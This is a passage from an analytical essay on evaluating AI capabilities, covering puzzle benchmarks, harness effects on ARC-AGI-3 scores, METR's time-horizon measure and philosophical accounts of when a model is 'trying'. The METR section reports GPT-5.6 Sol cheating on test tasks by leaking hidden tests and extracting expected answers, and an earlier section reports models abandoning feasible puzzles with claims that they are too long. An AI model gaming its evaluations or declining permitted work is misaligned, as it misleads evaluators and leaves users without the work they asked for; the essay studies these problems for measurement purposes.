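In a second version, two copies of the model took turns and shared a record of the moves. They did worse and began to struggle at four disks. In most trials they made only legal moves but went back and forth indefinitely without finishing, so they were failing to apply the method.

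The results for River Crossing were very different. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles. A puzzle is solvable if the boat holds at least four people, or if there are at most 2k − 1 pairs for a boat that holds k. Gemini solved crossings with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which take up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. It had little difficulty with three pairs and a boat for two, an 11-move crossing that most of the models Apple tested had failed. This shows that failing at that size is not a general limit of reasoning models. But Gemini 2.5 Pro is a different model from Claude and R1, so its success doesn't show that the original test was unfair to them.

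### Stopping too soon

Lawsen's claim that models stop by choice went largely unmeasured until Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) published *Lost in Context*. They sorted the failures of six models on 270 Tower of Hanoi puzzles, all of which fitted within the models' token limits. A panel of other language models checked each piece of reasoning for statements that the task was too long or exceeded the model's capacity. The researchers counted a failure as "context anxiety" if the model abandoned the puzzle with such a statement, and as one of capability if it attempted the puzzle and got it wrong.

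Claude 3.7 Sonnet abandoned the puzzle in 73.4% of its failures and DeepSeek-R1 in 66.3%, compared with 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The Apple paper relied most on the two models with the highest rates. Lawsen was therefore right that these models often stop early, although early stopping does not explain the illegal moves. The Apple researchers also discarded answers that did not follow the requested format, which may have removed some outright refusals from their sample.

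Igbinedion and colleagues suggest that the models overestimate the work involved. They asked each model afterwards how many tokens it thought the solution had needed. The estimates were about 24% too high when the reasoning contained complaints about length and about 19% too low otherwise. Answers with such complaints were also 15.3 percentage points less accurate, after adjustment for the model and the number of disks. But a model asked after it has given up may just be repeating the reason it already gave, so the estimates are weak evidence of what made it stop.

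A model that stops early resembles the driver who could manage a motorway but is too timid to join it. The researchers tested whether making a model less reluctant would let it solve more puzzles. They trained the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b further on correct solutions that contained no complaints about length. The training puzzles had even numbers of disks, and the test puzzles had odd numbers. With seven disks, the rate of complaints fell from 63% to 34%, but accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%. If there were 30 puzzles of that size, as in the main test, the model solved one before the training and two after it. With five disks, accuracy rose from 76.7% to 83.3%. For this model, at least, reluctance was hiding very little skill at the Tower of Hanoi. The gain was larger on small mazes that the training had not covered, where accuracy rose from 3.3% to 30.0%.

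### One move at a time

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, separated execution from planning more thoroughly. They put the solving strategy in the prompt, barred all tools, and asked for one move per request, carrying over only the current position between requests. This removes the long output and the earlier mistakes that can lead a model to make new ones. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any step.

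Errors that are rare and spread out respond well to voting. If a model gets a move wrong 8% of the time, the majority of three independent answers is wrong at most

3 × 0.08² × 0.92 + 0.08³ ≈ 1.8%

of the time, and more votes reduce this further. Pushkin and Abbé credit Meyerson and colleagues with a breakthrough on the Tower of Hanoi that used single moves and voting in this way.

In Checker Jumping, by contrast, models make almost no errors on most steps and many errors on a few. With 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 was wrong more than half the time on some steps. Voting doesn't help on those steps because the wrong answer wins. A model could be nearly perfect on 250 steps and still fail every puzzle because of one other step. The assumption that errors are independent and occur at a constant rate therefore fits the Tower of Hanoi fairly well under these conditions, but not Checker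 Jumping.

These hard steps come close to a real gap in skill, because the model had the strategy, a short prompt and only one move to make. But the gap was not complete, since both o4-mini and GPT-5.2 did better on their hardest steps when the researchers asked for eight moves ahead instead of one. A procedure based on this let o4-mini solve puzzles with 13 checkers of each colour, which take 195 moves. The hard steps also differed from model to model, so they are not just the hard parts of the puzzle. Both OpenAI models ran at low reasoning effort, and a higher setting might have removed some of the errors.

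The harness is partly responsible for success in this setup. It tracks the position, determines when to ask the model again and counts the votes. The models Apple tested had no such support. The results show that a model can usually choose the next move when software handles these other tasks.

Newer models still fail when they have to do everything in one answer. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and three others on nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. Across the tasks, accuracy was high on small puzzles but dropped abruptly as they grew, often by more than 50%, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. The models in these 2026 papers all came out in 2025, so the results do not show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

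Utsho and colleagues treat the abrupt failure as a sign that models rely on brittle rules of thumb, arguing that genuine reasoning would get worse gradually. Their own formula counts against this for the Tower of Hanoi. They too approximate the chance of success as p^(2^N − 1). With a per-move accuracy p of 0.999, that chance falls from 77% at eight disks to under 2% at twelve, even if the solver reasons in the same way throughout. Abrupt failure is better evidence of brittle rules on puzzles whose solutions grow slowly.

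### Writing a program instead

Lawsen also asked models for a program that prints the solution, since a full list of moves for 15 disks would take about 328,000 tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 each wrote a function in the programming language Lua with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not list the moves for eight disks in Apple's test. Lawsen gives no exact figures and admits that there were too few trials for firm statistics.

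Shojaee and colleagues reject tool use for their purposes. They compare a model that uses tools to a student who wants to use software on a calculus exam, when the teacher already has the answers and wants to find out what the student understands. The comparison doesn't quite fit, because Lawsen's models wrote a solver rather than using someone else's, and a student who could program a computer to integrate would have shown the teacher a good deal of understanding.

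Their other reason is stronger. Programs for the Tower of Hanoi are standard textbook examples and are very probably in the training data, so a model could reproduce one from memory without being able to work it out. An evaluator could test this by changing the rules. For example, if the player may not move a disk directly between the first and third pegs, the shortest solution for N disks takes 3^N − 1 moves, and the usual program breaks the new rule within two moves. That variant is also fairly well known, so a newly invented rule would be a better test.

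### Demands that are not part of the skill

Developmental psychologists have long had the same problem with children, who may fail a test because they don't understand the question or cannot hold it in mind. Such auxiliary demands also complicate comparisons between people and machines. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies Chomsky's distinction to image-recognition programs. Some images look like meaningless static to people, while a program confidently labels them as familiar objects. This may not mean that the program sees them differently from people, because it has to pick a label from a fixed list and cannot reply that it sees static. In experiments where people also had to choose from a list, they picked the program's label more often than chance would explain. Firestone therefore asks for "species-fair" comparisons, in which both sides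 face similar constraints.

By that standard, a person who competes with a model on the Tower of Hanoi should have to write out all 1,023 moves in one go without touching any disks. Many people who know the method would probably make a mistake. A person with real disks can see where each one is, while a model in Apple's test had to keep track of them in text.

Hu and Frank measured the effect of such demands in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024). They tested models on four tasks, each with a more demanding method and a less demanding one. For analogies and questions with a tempting wrong answer, the demanding method required the model to produce an answer, while the easier one compared the probabilities it gave to answers supplied by the experimenters. For word prediction and grammar judgment, the demanding method asked the model a question about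 words or sentences, while the easier one directly measured the probabilities it gave to those words or sentences.

The demanding methods gave lower scores on all four tasks, and the gap was largest for small models and those with less training. A demanding test can therefore exaggerate how much skill a model gains as it grows, because part of the improvement comes from coping better with the test. Raw scores should be compared with some caution, because guessing gets half the answers right when a model picks between two, but not when it has to produce one.

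Millière and Rathkopf distinguish three kinds of auxiliary factor. The test may require something extra, as in Hu and Frank's experiments. The model may have too little computation available, as with a small reasoning allowance. Or another process inside the model may interfere with the one that would produce the right answer. In the Tower of Hanoi, writing the long list in a fixed format is an extra demand, and a 64,000-token limit would leave the model too little computation for puzzles with 13 or more disks. A memorised pattern for smaller puzzles could also interfere by overriding the general method, but detecting this would require looking inside the model.

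### When the excuse is legitimate

Katzir (2023), in *Why large language models are poor theories of human linguistic competence*, denies that language models have a gap between competence and performance. People can work out nested sentences that overtax their memory if they have more time or pen and paper. In Katzir's view, a language model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, so its failures show a lack of competence.

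It is hard to maintain that behaviour directly reflects competence in present systems. With the same weights, R1 solved some eight-disk puzzles under ordinary sampling but failed at that size at a temperature of zero. A serving fault can also ruin answers that the model would otherwise get right. If behaviour directly reflected competence, adjusting a setting would change the model's competence. Katzir could reply that competence belongs to the model together with its settings, but then the word would mean something close to complete competence and would no longer refer to what the model has learned.

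Hu and Levy's *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, which assesses competence from a model's probabilities, suggests another test for the Tower of Hanoi. For each move i, an evaluator would give the model the correct moves before it and read the probability qᵢ that the model assigns to the correct move. Early mistakes could then not affect later steps, and the product q₁ × q₂ × … × q₁₀₂₃ would be the chance of writing the whole list correctly by sampling. The individual values would also show whether errors are spread evenly or concentrated on a few steps.

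A reasoning model may work out a move before writing it down, so the method would understate what the model can do if it took a reading without that reasoning. A low probability for one correct string also does not mean that the model is more likely to write a wrong one, because there is more than one legal way to move the stack and more than one way to write a move.

An evaluator who accepts that performance can fall short of competence risks excusing every failure. A defender could blame any failed puzzle on the length of the list, then on the length of the portions, then on the model's reluctance, and no result would ever count against the model's skill. Such an excuse is legitimate only if the defender names a particular demand and predicts what will happen without it. The claim that models lacked room for their answers implied that they would do better in short portions, but Gemini still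 broke down at eight disks. The claim about impossible crossings was correct regardless of how the models performed. The claim about early stopping has good support for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1, but training gpt-oss-20b to complain half as often hardly helped it with seven disks.

An evaluator who removes a demand must also keep the task intact. A model asked for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi may recall one from memory, and a harness that tracks the disks does part of the solving. If the model succeeds only with this kind of help, the evaluator has learned what the model can do with help, which may be useful, but has not shown that the original failure was superficial.

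An evaluator could measure the demand of the long output separately by giving the model a correct list of the 1,023 moves for ten disks and asking it to copy the list in the same format. Copying requires the same long output but no knowledge of the puzzle. If the model copies the list perfectly every time but fails to produce it when solving the puzzle, length alone does not explain the failure. If it copies the list correctly only one time in three, a success rate of about 36% on the ten-disk puzzle would be no reason to doubt that it knows the method.

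## One model, two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3

A harness that only preserves the model's own earlier thinking does not obviously do any of the solving, unlike one that tracks the disks in a Tower of Hanoi puzzle. In early September 2026, on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the nonprofit ARC Prize published two scores for the model on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% in a harness called Standard and 99.9% in one called Provider Adapter.

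ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games on a two-dimensional grid. Players get no explanation of the rules or the goal, so they have to work out how to finish each level by trying actions and seeing what happens. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public and reports that people can solve all of them, though not that each person solved them all. OpenAI estimates from the logs of the public games that the average tester would have scored 48%.

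The score depends on how many actions the player needs. Let h be the human baseline for a level, roughly the median number of actions among people who completed it, and let a be the number the model took. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that describes the benchmark, the level score is

(h / a)²,

up to a maximum of 115%. If people need 10 actions and the model takes 100, it scores 1%. The total is the average over all the games. If all levels counted equally, a model could score 62.7% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than people need, or by matching people on 63% of the levels and failing the rest. The second pattern is probably closer to what happened, since ARC Prize observes that once the best models understand a game, they generally play it about as efficiently as people do.

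### What each harness kept

A model retains nothing between requests except what the harness puts back into its context. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model selects which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses features that the developer designed for its own model. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and shortens long conversations by compaction, which replaces older material with a summary. The weights, games, available moves and scoring were the same in both harnesses.

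| Reasoning effort | Standard | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

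The two headline scores come from different effort levels because each is the harness's best result. With both harnesses at the same effort level, the gap is 35.9 points at max and 45.1 at high. Changing the effort level changed the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness and only about 3 in the Provider Adapter.

OpenAI had offered an explanation for such gaps five weeks earlier. Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% in ARC Prize's official test, and *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) attributed the low score to the test's harness. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000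 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens.

This explains why effort mattered so much in the Standard harness, since working out a game again on every move takes a lot of reasoning. It does not easily explain the bottom row, where the Provider Adapter added 61.5 points even though reasoning effort was set to none and there should have been little private reasoning to preserve. Compaction may account for much of that gain, but ARC Prize's table does not separate its effect from that of preserved reasoning. In the Standard harness, low effort scored worse than none, but each score comes from a single run, so this odd result should not be given much weight.

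The Provider Adapter scores are strong evidence that Astra's weights hold the skill of learning these games. Retained reasoning contains nothing about an unfamiliar game until the model writes it, and Sol scored only 38.3% with the same two features, though on a different set of games. Much of this skill did not show in the Standard harness. The cause resembles the Claude Code bug that deleted old reasoning, except that ARC Prize chose its design deliberately.

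The Standard harness also tests how well a model chooses what to write down. ARC Prize found that Astra invented a compact shorthand for its notes. One note gave the turn, the player's coordinates, the direction the player faced and that the player was carrying nothing. A model that took perfect notes would lose little when its reasoning disappeared. Note-taking is an auxiliary demand when an evaluator is testing whether the model can learn a game, but part of the skill when the test is of how well it manages its own memory.

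### How people read the gap

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under one minimal interface, and it believes that a future AGI (artificial general intelligence) should be able to solve the benchmark through that interface. It uses the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, and it does not regard either of Astra's as proof of AGI.

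OpenAI featured the higher score in its launch post. In July, it argued that a test that discards a model's earlier thoughts measures the model in a state most users never see, because OpenAI trains its models to reason with those thoughts in view and keeps them in ChatGPT and Codex. OpenAI recommends that anyone comparing models use its production settings.

ARC Prize originally kept custom harnesses off its official leaderboard because people can build the solution into them. The Decoder reports a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game in a handmade harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet was more specific after OpenAI's July post, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted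 general settings available to every customer. He said differences in settings between developers create "a potential parity issue", which he considers acceptable when the settings and cost are reported clearly.

Chollet's line is sensible, but a score alone does not show which side of it a harness falls on. Strands Agents says that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in its open-source harness. The official score was 30.16%, though ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that the short testing window allowed only one effort level. Finding out whether the harness only helped Opus 5 remember or also guided its play would require reading the harness's code and testing it on games its makers had never seen. The Provider Adapter is also hard to check, because ARC Prize cannot read the reasoning it preserves. Outsiders therefore have to trust OpenAI about what passes between requests.

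TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises a comparison that spread widely after the launch, including in TNW's own coverage, between Astra's 99.9% in the Provider Adapter and Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. TNW also reports that the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use the word "benchmaxxing" for re-running evaluations under different conditions until the number improves. That criticism is only partly fair to the ARC-AGI-3 result. OpenAI had argued for these settings before Astra came out, ARC Prize published every effort level, and choosing the best of the six Provider Adapter runs added at most 3.2 points.

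Neither harness tests models under the same conditions as the human testers. People remember their own thoughts from one move to the next, so a harness that deletes a model's reasoning gives it a handicap that no human tester had. But ARC Prize says the human testers had no scratch pad, whereas even the Standard harness lets a model keep written notes.

### Whether the ranking changes

Later models show the same pattern. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% in November 2026, without naming the harness. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives both models' scores in the Standard harness, and the scores of Google's Gemini 4 Argon in both harnesses. Fable's 97.72% almost certainly comes from the Provider Adapter, since it is far above the model's Standard score.

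| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points in the Standard harness and loses to it by about 2 in the Provider Adapter. The 2-point lead is weak evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra is better at the games. All four models score so close to the maximum in the Provider Adapter that their scores hardly differ, and a single run could reverse that lead.

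The gaps are also hard to interpret. Argon may depend more than Fable on having its reasoning preserved. Or Argon may be the weaker player, and both models may score too close to the maximum with the Provider Adapter for the difference to show. Harder games would help distinguish these explanations. If Argon kept up with Fable using the Provider Adapter on games where both had room to improve, the Standard harness would be the more likely cause of Argon's low score.

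The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (October 2025), from the Princeton group that runs the CORE-Bench leaderboard, tested models and harnesses more broadly. It covered 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks in programming, web browsing, science and customer service, with some models run in more than one harness. More reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of the comparisons, whereas Astra mostly did better with more effort in ARC Prize's Standard harness. An effort level that helps a model on one benchmark may therefore harm it on another, which is a reason to test models and settings together instead of choosing the model first. The same applies to harnesses, since Claude Opus 4.5 scored lower than Sonnet 4.5 on CORE-Bench until both ran in Claude Code.

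### Where the agent ends

Before we can say what Astra can do, we have to decide what counts as part of Astra. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) analyse a capability roughly as what a model would reliably succeed at if it "tried", which also requires deciding what belongs to the model. They include only what evaluators hold fixed across all evaluations and treat whatever varies as a background condition. In practice, evaluators vary the sampling method, the prompts and the surrounding software, so Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core function, which the weights and architecture determine. They even leave out the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, although developers train a model with one particular tokenizer.

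By this rule, ARC Prize tested one model under two background conditions. Both scores belong to Astra, but neither measures the model apart from a harness. That seems right, and it fits with treating the weights as skill and the harness as situation. But it makes the boundary between model and situation depend on which harnesses evaluators happen to use. If everyone had always used the Standard harness, it would have counted as part of the model, and "Astra" would have meant a system that loses its reasoning after each move. The first Provider Adapter run would then have changed the meaning of "Astra", even though nothing in Astra itself had changed.

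The rule's result also depends on whose evaluations it covers. OpenAI can run Astra's weights without its usual serving software, but an outside evaluator cannot. Some of that software therefore counts as part of the model if "all evaluations" means those open to outsiders, but as background if it means those that anyone, including OpenAI, could carry out. The second reading is better for a claim about skill, but under it outsiders cannot test the model they are talking about.

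Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what a person can do with it. An inexperienced programmer might be able to create malware using a model that could not create any on its own. Similarly, if the vendor's figure for Strands is right, its engineers can clear ARC-AGI-3 using Opus 5, but whether Opus 5 itself can clear it depends on how much their harness contributes.

José Hernández-Orallo, who studies how to measure intelligence in people, animals and machines, argues for testing agents with the tools they normally use. We treat people this way. Kittle's patient can write even though she needs a special keyboard, and it would be perverse to test her writing without it. On this view, Astra's relevant score is the one from the Provider Adapter, because OpenAI's products normally preserve the model's reasoning. Harding and Sharadin support part of this view, saying that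 an evaluation gains "ecological validity" by resembling the conditions of use.

It is less clear which tools a new model normally uses. Codex can run programs, but the Provider Adapter did not give Astra that ability. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find a route, another for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. If models should be tested with their normal tools, there is at least as much reason to treat that run as representative of Astra as there is for the 99.9% result. ARC Prize attributes its results to the model and tools together, partly because human testers had no way to run code. A developer could also exploit the principle by shipping a puzzle solver with every copy of its model, making the solver one of the model's normal tools.

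When models are compared on a common harness, no developer can raise its score with better surrounding software. This supports comparing Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%. But the same software can affect two models unequally, for example by deleting reasoning that one was trained to use and the other hardly needs. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize's interface to OpenAI's models lacked features that the interface to Claude already had. If it did, the harness differed in a relevant way between the two developers' models. The 62.7% score would also be the wrong figure for a company that always runs Astra with its reasoning preserved, because it was measured in a setup the company will never use.

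The higher score is better evidence of Astra's skill, because the harnesses seem to differ in memory and not in how much they help with the games. The lower score is still evidence about the weights, since a model with better judgment about what to write down would have scored higher. An evaluator can report both results without deciding whether the harness is part of the agent, as long as each score comes with a description of what the model was allowed to keep.

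### What the money buys

An agent's budget is also part of its situation. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's runs cost about $40,000 in total, or less than $2 each, while the cheapest of Astra's twelve ARC-AGI-3 tests cost $17,332. All twelve exceeded the limit of $10,000 per run in ARC Prize's testing policy. At max effort, $10,000 would have covered about 58% of the cost of the Provider Adapter test and 38% of the cost of the Standard one, so a strict limit would have affected the two harnesses differently.

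Limiting a model's reasoning effort does not reliably limit spending. In the Standard harness, Astra cost $26,098 at max effort and $49,791 with effort set to none. ARC-AGI-3's score accounts for neither effort nor cost, since it counts only actions in the game. A model that takes an hour and hundreds of dollars to make one good move gets the same credit as a model that makes the move immediately. This suits a benchmark about learning from little experience, but the score would mislead a firm that has to pay for the model's reasoning time.

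Comparing a model's budget with a person's again raises the question of where the agent ends. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, plus a $5 bonus for each game completed. It also estimates that the electricity to power a brain for one game would cost about 0.067 cents, roughly 1/19,000 of the $12.78. The fee pays for a person's time and willingness as well as her thinking, and a model's price includes any profit the developer makes, so comparing that price with either human figure doesn't give a simple ratio of human to machine effort.

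Money matters differently when success is rare. On Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set (September 2026), which consists of unsolved mathematical problems, AI systems solved two problems under the fixed budget and reportedly five across all attempts. The first count measures what the systems achieved at a stated price, which allows a fair comparison with the next model tested. The second is closer to what a mathematician would want to know, since a correct proof is equally valuable however many failures came before it.

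A larger budget alone may not explain the three additional problems. Other attempts may have used a different model, a better harness or hints from a mathematician, and making many attempts, like repeated sampling, raises the chance that one succeeds by luck. To separate these explanations, an evaluator would need a record of every attempt on those problems, including failures, with its setup and cost.

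## METR's three results for one model: deciding whether it was trying

Even with a complete record of a system's attempts, its score depends on how evaluators count them. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated three very different results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from one set of runs. The model had cheated in some of the runs, and METR counted those as failures in one calculation, counted them as successes in another, and excluded them from the third.

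### Measuring a model in human working time

METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds on half its attempts. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, and models are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, gave OpenAI's o3 a horizon of about 110 minutes.

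METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR estimates the time a task takes a person. For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt them, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. It then takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so a task that takes one person one hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. The contractors know little about a project beforehand, so they probably take longer than someone who works on it every day.

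The model then attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times, and METR fits a curve of success against task length. The curve has the form

P(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/H)^β],

where P(t) is the chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours, H is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance is one half. That does not mean the model has an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it completed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

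Long horizons are very sensitive to the success rate on long tasks. Solving the formula for H gives

H = t × [P(t) / (1 − P(t))]^(1/β).

If β is 0.6 and a model completes 45% of 16-hour tasks, its horizon is about 11 hours. If it completed 70% of them, the horizon would be about 66 hours, and at 85% it would be about 288 hours. Slightly less than doubling the success rate, from 45% to 85%, therefore makes the horizon about 25 times as long. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. By then it had only 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, up from 14 (METR, 2026).

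### 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270

METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated in ReAct, a basic harness in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting.

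| How METR counted cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Sol was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 under that rule. It also notes that 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. When METR discarded the cheating runs instead, the top of the interval was 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because discarding those runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

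METR considers none of the three figures robust. The two lower figures also depend on how much cheating its reviewers caught, since an undetected cheat counts as a success in both. METR still judged, based on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend, that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research work. That judgment may well be right, but METR's own measurement contributes little to it. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though METR states that it did not change its conclusions in response to the review.

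Suppose a model makes 100 runs, of which 40 are honest successes, 30 are honest failures, and 30 are cheats that pass the automatic scorer. Counting cheats as failures gives 40%, the rate at which the model delivers an honest solution. Discarding them gives 40/70, or 57%, its success rate when it does not cheat. Counting them as successes gives 70%, the rate at which it passes the scorer.

An evaluator who wants to know about the model's skill is instead asking how often it would succeed if it always tried to solve the task. If it would have solved x of the 30 tasks on which it cheated, its success rate would be (40 + x)/100, which is between 40% and 70%. An evaluator who discards the cheats is assuming that x is about 17, meaning that the model would have succeeded at the same rate on those tasks as on the others.

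### Three ways for a simple test to go wrong

Harding and Sharadin propose a way to work out what a model can do when it does not always try. They adapt the conditional analysis of ability, under which someone can do whatever they would do if they tried. They start with a deliberately naive test and illustrate it with Kevin, a man who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries.

Each vase is a query, and Kevin succeeds if he classifies it correctly. The background conditions include the lighting, how long he has, and whether he may pick up the vase. For a language model adding two-digit numbers, a query is a pair of numbers, and the background conditions include the wording of the prompt, the sampling method and the software around the model. The naive test presents one query under one set of background conditions. The evaluator concludes that the model has the ability if it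 succeeds and lacks the ability if it fails.

One fault of this test is that a single success may be luck. Kevin could guess right about one vase. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It has some chance of producing any answer, including a correct proof or a good translation, but hardly anyone would say it can prove theorems or translate. The evaluator therefore needs many queries, and a few hand-picked successes are weak evidence.

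A single failure is just as hard to interpret, because Kevin may be distracted or the room may be dark. Language models often do much better when the prompt includes worked examples or asks for step-by-step reasoning, so a failure without these does not show that the model lacks the ability. The evaluator can address this by testing under several sets of background conditions. With both changes to the test, a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds under at least one set of conditions. Harding and Sharadin think that most people who work on AI models use the word "capability" in roughly this sense.

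Reliable success can still be a coincidence. Kevin could score highly without being able to detect forgeries if he had memorised the vases' labels, or if he were separating worn vases from well-kept ones in a collection where the worn ones happen to be forgeries. Sosa discusses a similar problem, in which a benign angel, rather than the person's competence, brings about a competent person's success. He answers it by requiring the success to manifest the competence.

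Language models have done much the same as Kevin. Harding and Sharadin cite McCoy and colleagues, who studied BERT, an early model, on a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another. BERT scored well largely by following crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. It did worse on examples where these rules gave the wrong answer. Harding and Sharadin also cite Kıcıman and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a public dataset used to test reasoning about cause and effect.

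### Testing whether a model is trying to add

To exclude coincidences, Harding and Sharadin add a condition. Let M be a model and φ a task, with an agreed standard of success. Then

A model M can do φ if and only if, under some set of background conditions, M reliably succeeds at φ across queries when its output is best explained by its being directed at φ.

As shorthand, they call an output "trying" when the best explanation for it is that it was directed at the task. A good explanation here is one that correctly predicts what the model would produce if the input changed. They do not mean that the model has a will or intentions.

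They propose a behavioural test with two kinds of change. If a model is trying to do the task, its output should change when the query itself changes (a relevant change) and stay the same when only the wording changes (an irrelevant change).

Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, it should answer 58 when the evaluator changes 23 to 24, and still answer 57 when the evaluator replaces the plus sign with the word "plus". But the model might also answer 57 without adding, if the prompt first tells it to output 57 whatever it is asked, or to output a random number between 50 and 60.

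| Instruction before the sum | Change 23 to 24 | Write "plus" for "+" | Is the model trying to add? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 57 | Yes |
| Output 57 whatever the question | 57 | 57 | No, it ignores the numbers |
| Output a random number from 50 to 60 | any number from 50 to 60 | any number from 50 to 60 | No, the answer changes for no reason |

The evaluator can also test the rival explanation that the model is only repeating the number in the instruction. If it is, changing that number from 57 to 61 should make it output 61. Testing whether the model is choosing at random takes more than one change, because a model that chose evenly among the eleven whole numbers would output 57 again one time in eleven. The chance that it would do so after each of two separate rewordings is 1 in 121.

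A model can count as trying to add even if its answers are always wrong. Suppose it answers 56 to 23 + 34, however the evaluator phrases the question, and 57 to 24 + 34. It counts as trying because its answers change when the numbers change but not when only the wording does. Failures like these are evidence that the model lacks the ability, while a refusal or an answer that merely repeats an instruction is not.

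The full evaluation protocol has four steps, slightly condensed here:

1. Settle what counts as success at the task, and prepare many queries.
2. Run the queries under each of several sets of background conditions.
3. Check each output with a test for trying that was fixed beforehand, and throw away the outputs that do not pass.
4. Conclude that the model has the ability if, under at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeds on the queries where it tried. Otherwise, conclude that it does not.

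Harding and Sharadin call the third step rejection sampling. Fixing the test beforehand matters because an evaluator who had seen the scores could dismiss any inconvenient failure as a lack of effort. Harding and Sharadin warn that the evidence gets weaker as the evaluator discards more outputs, and that a model that tries on only a narrow range of queries gives little basis for any conclusion.

### Applying the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol

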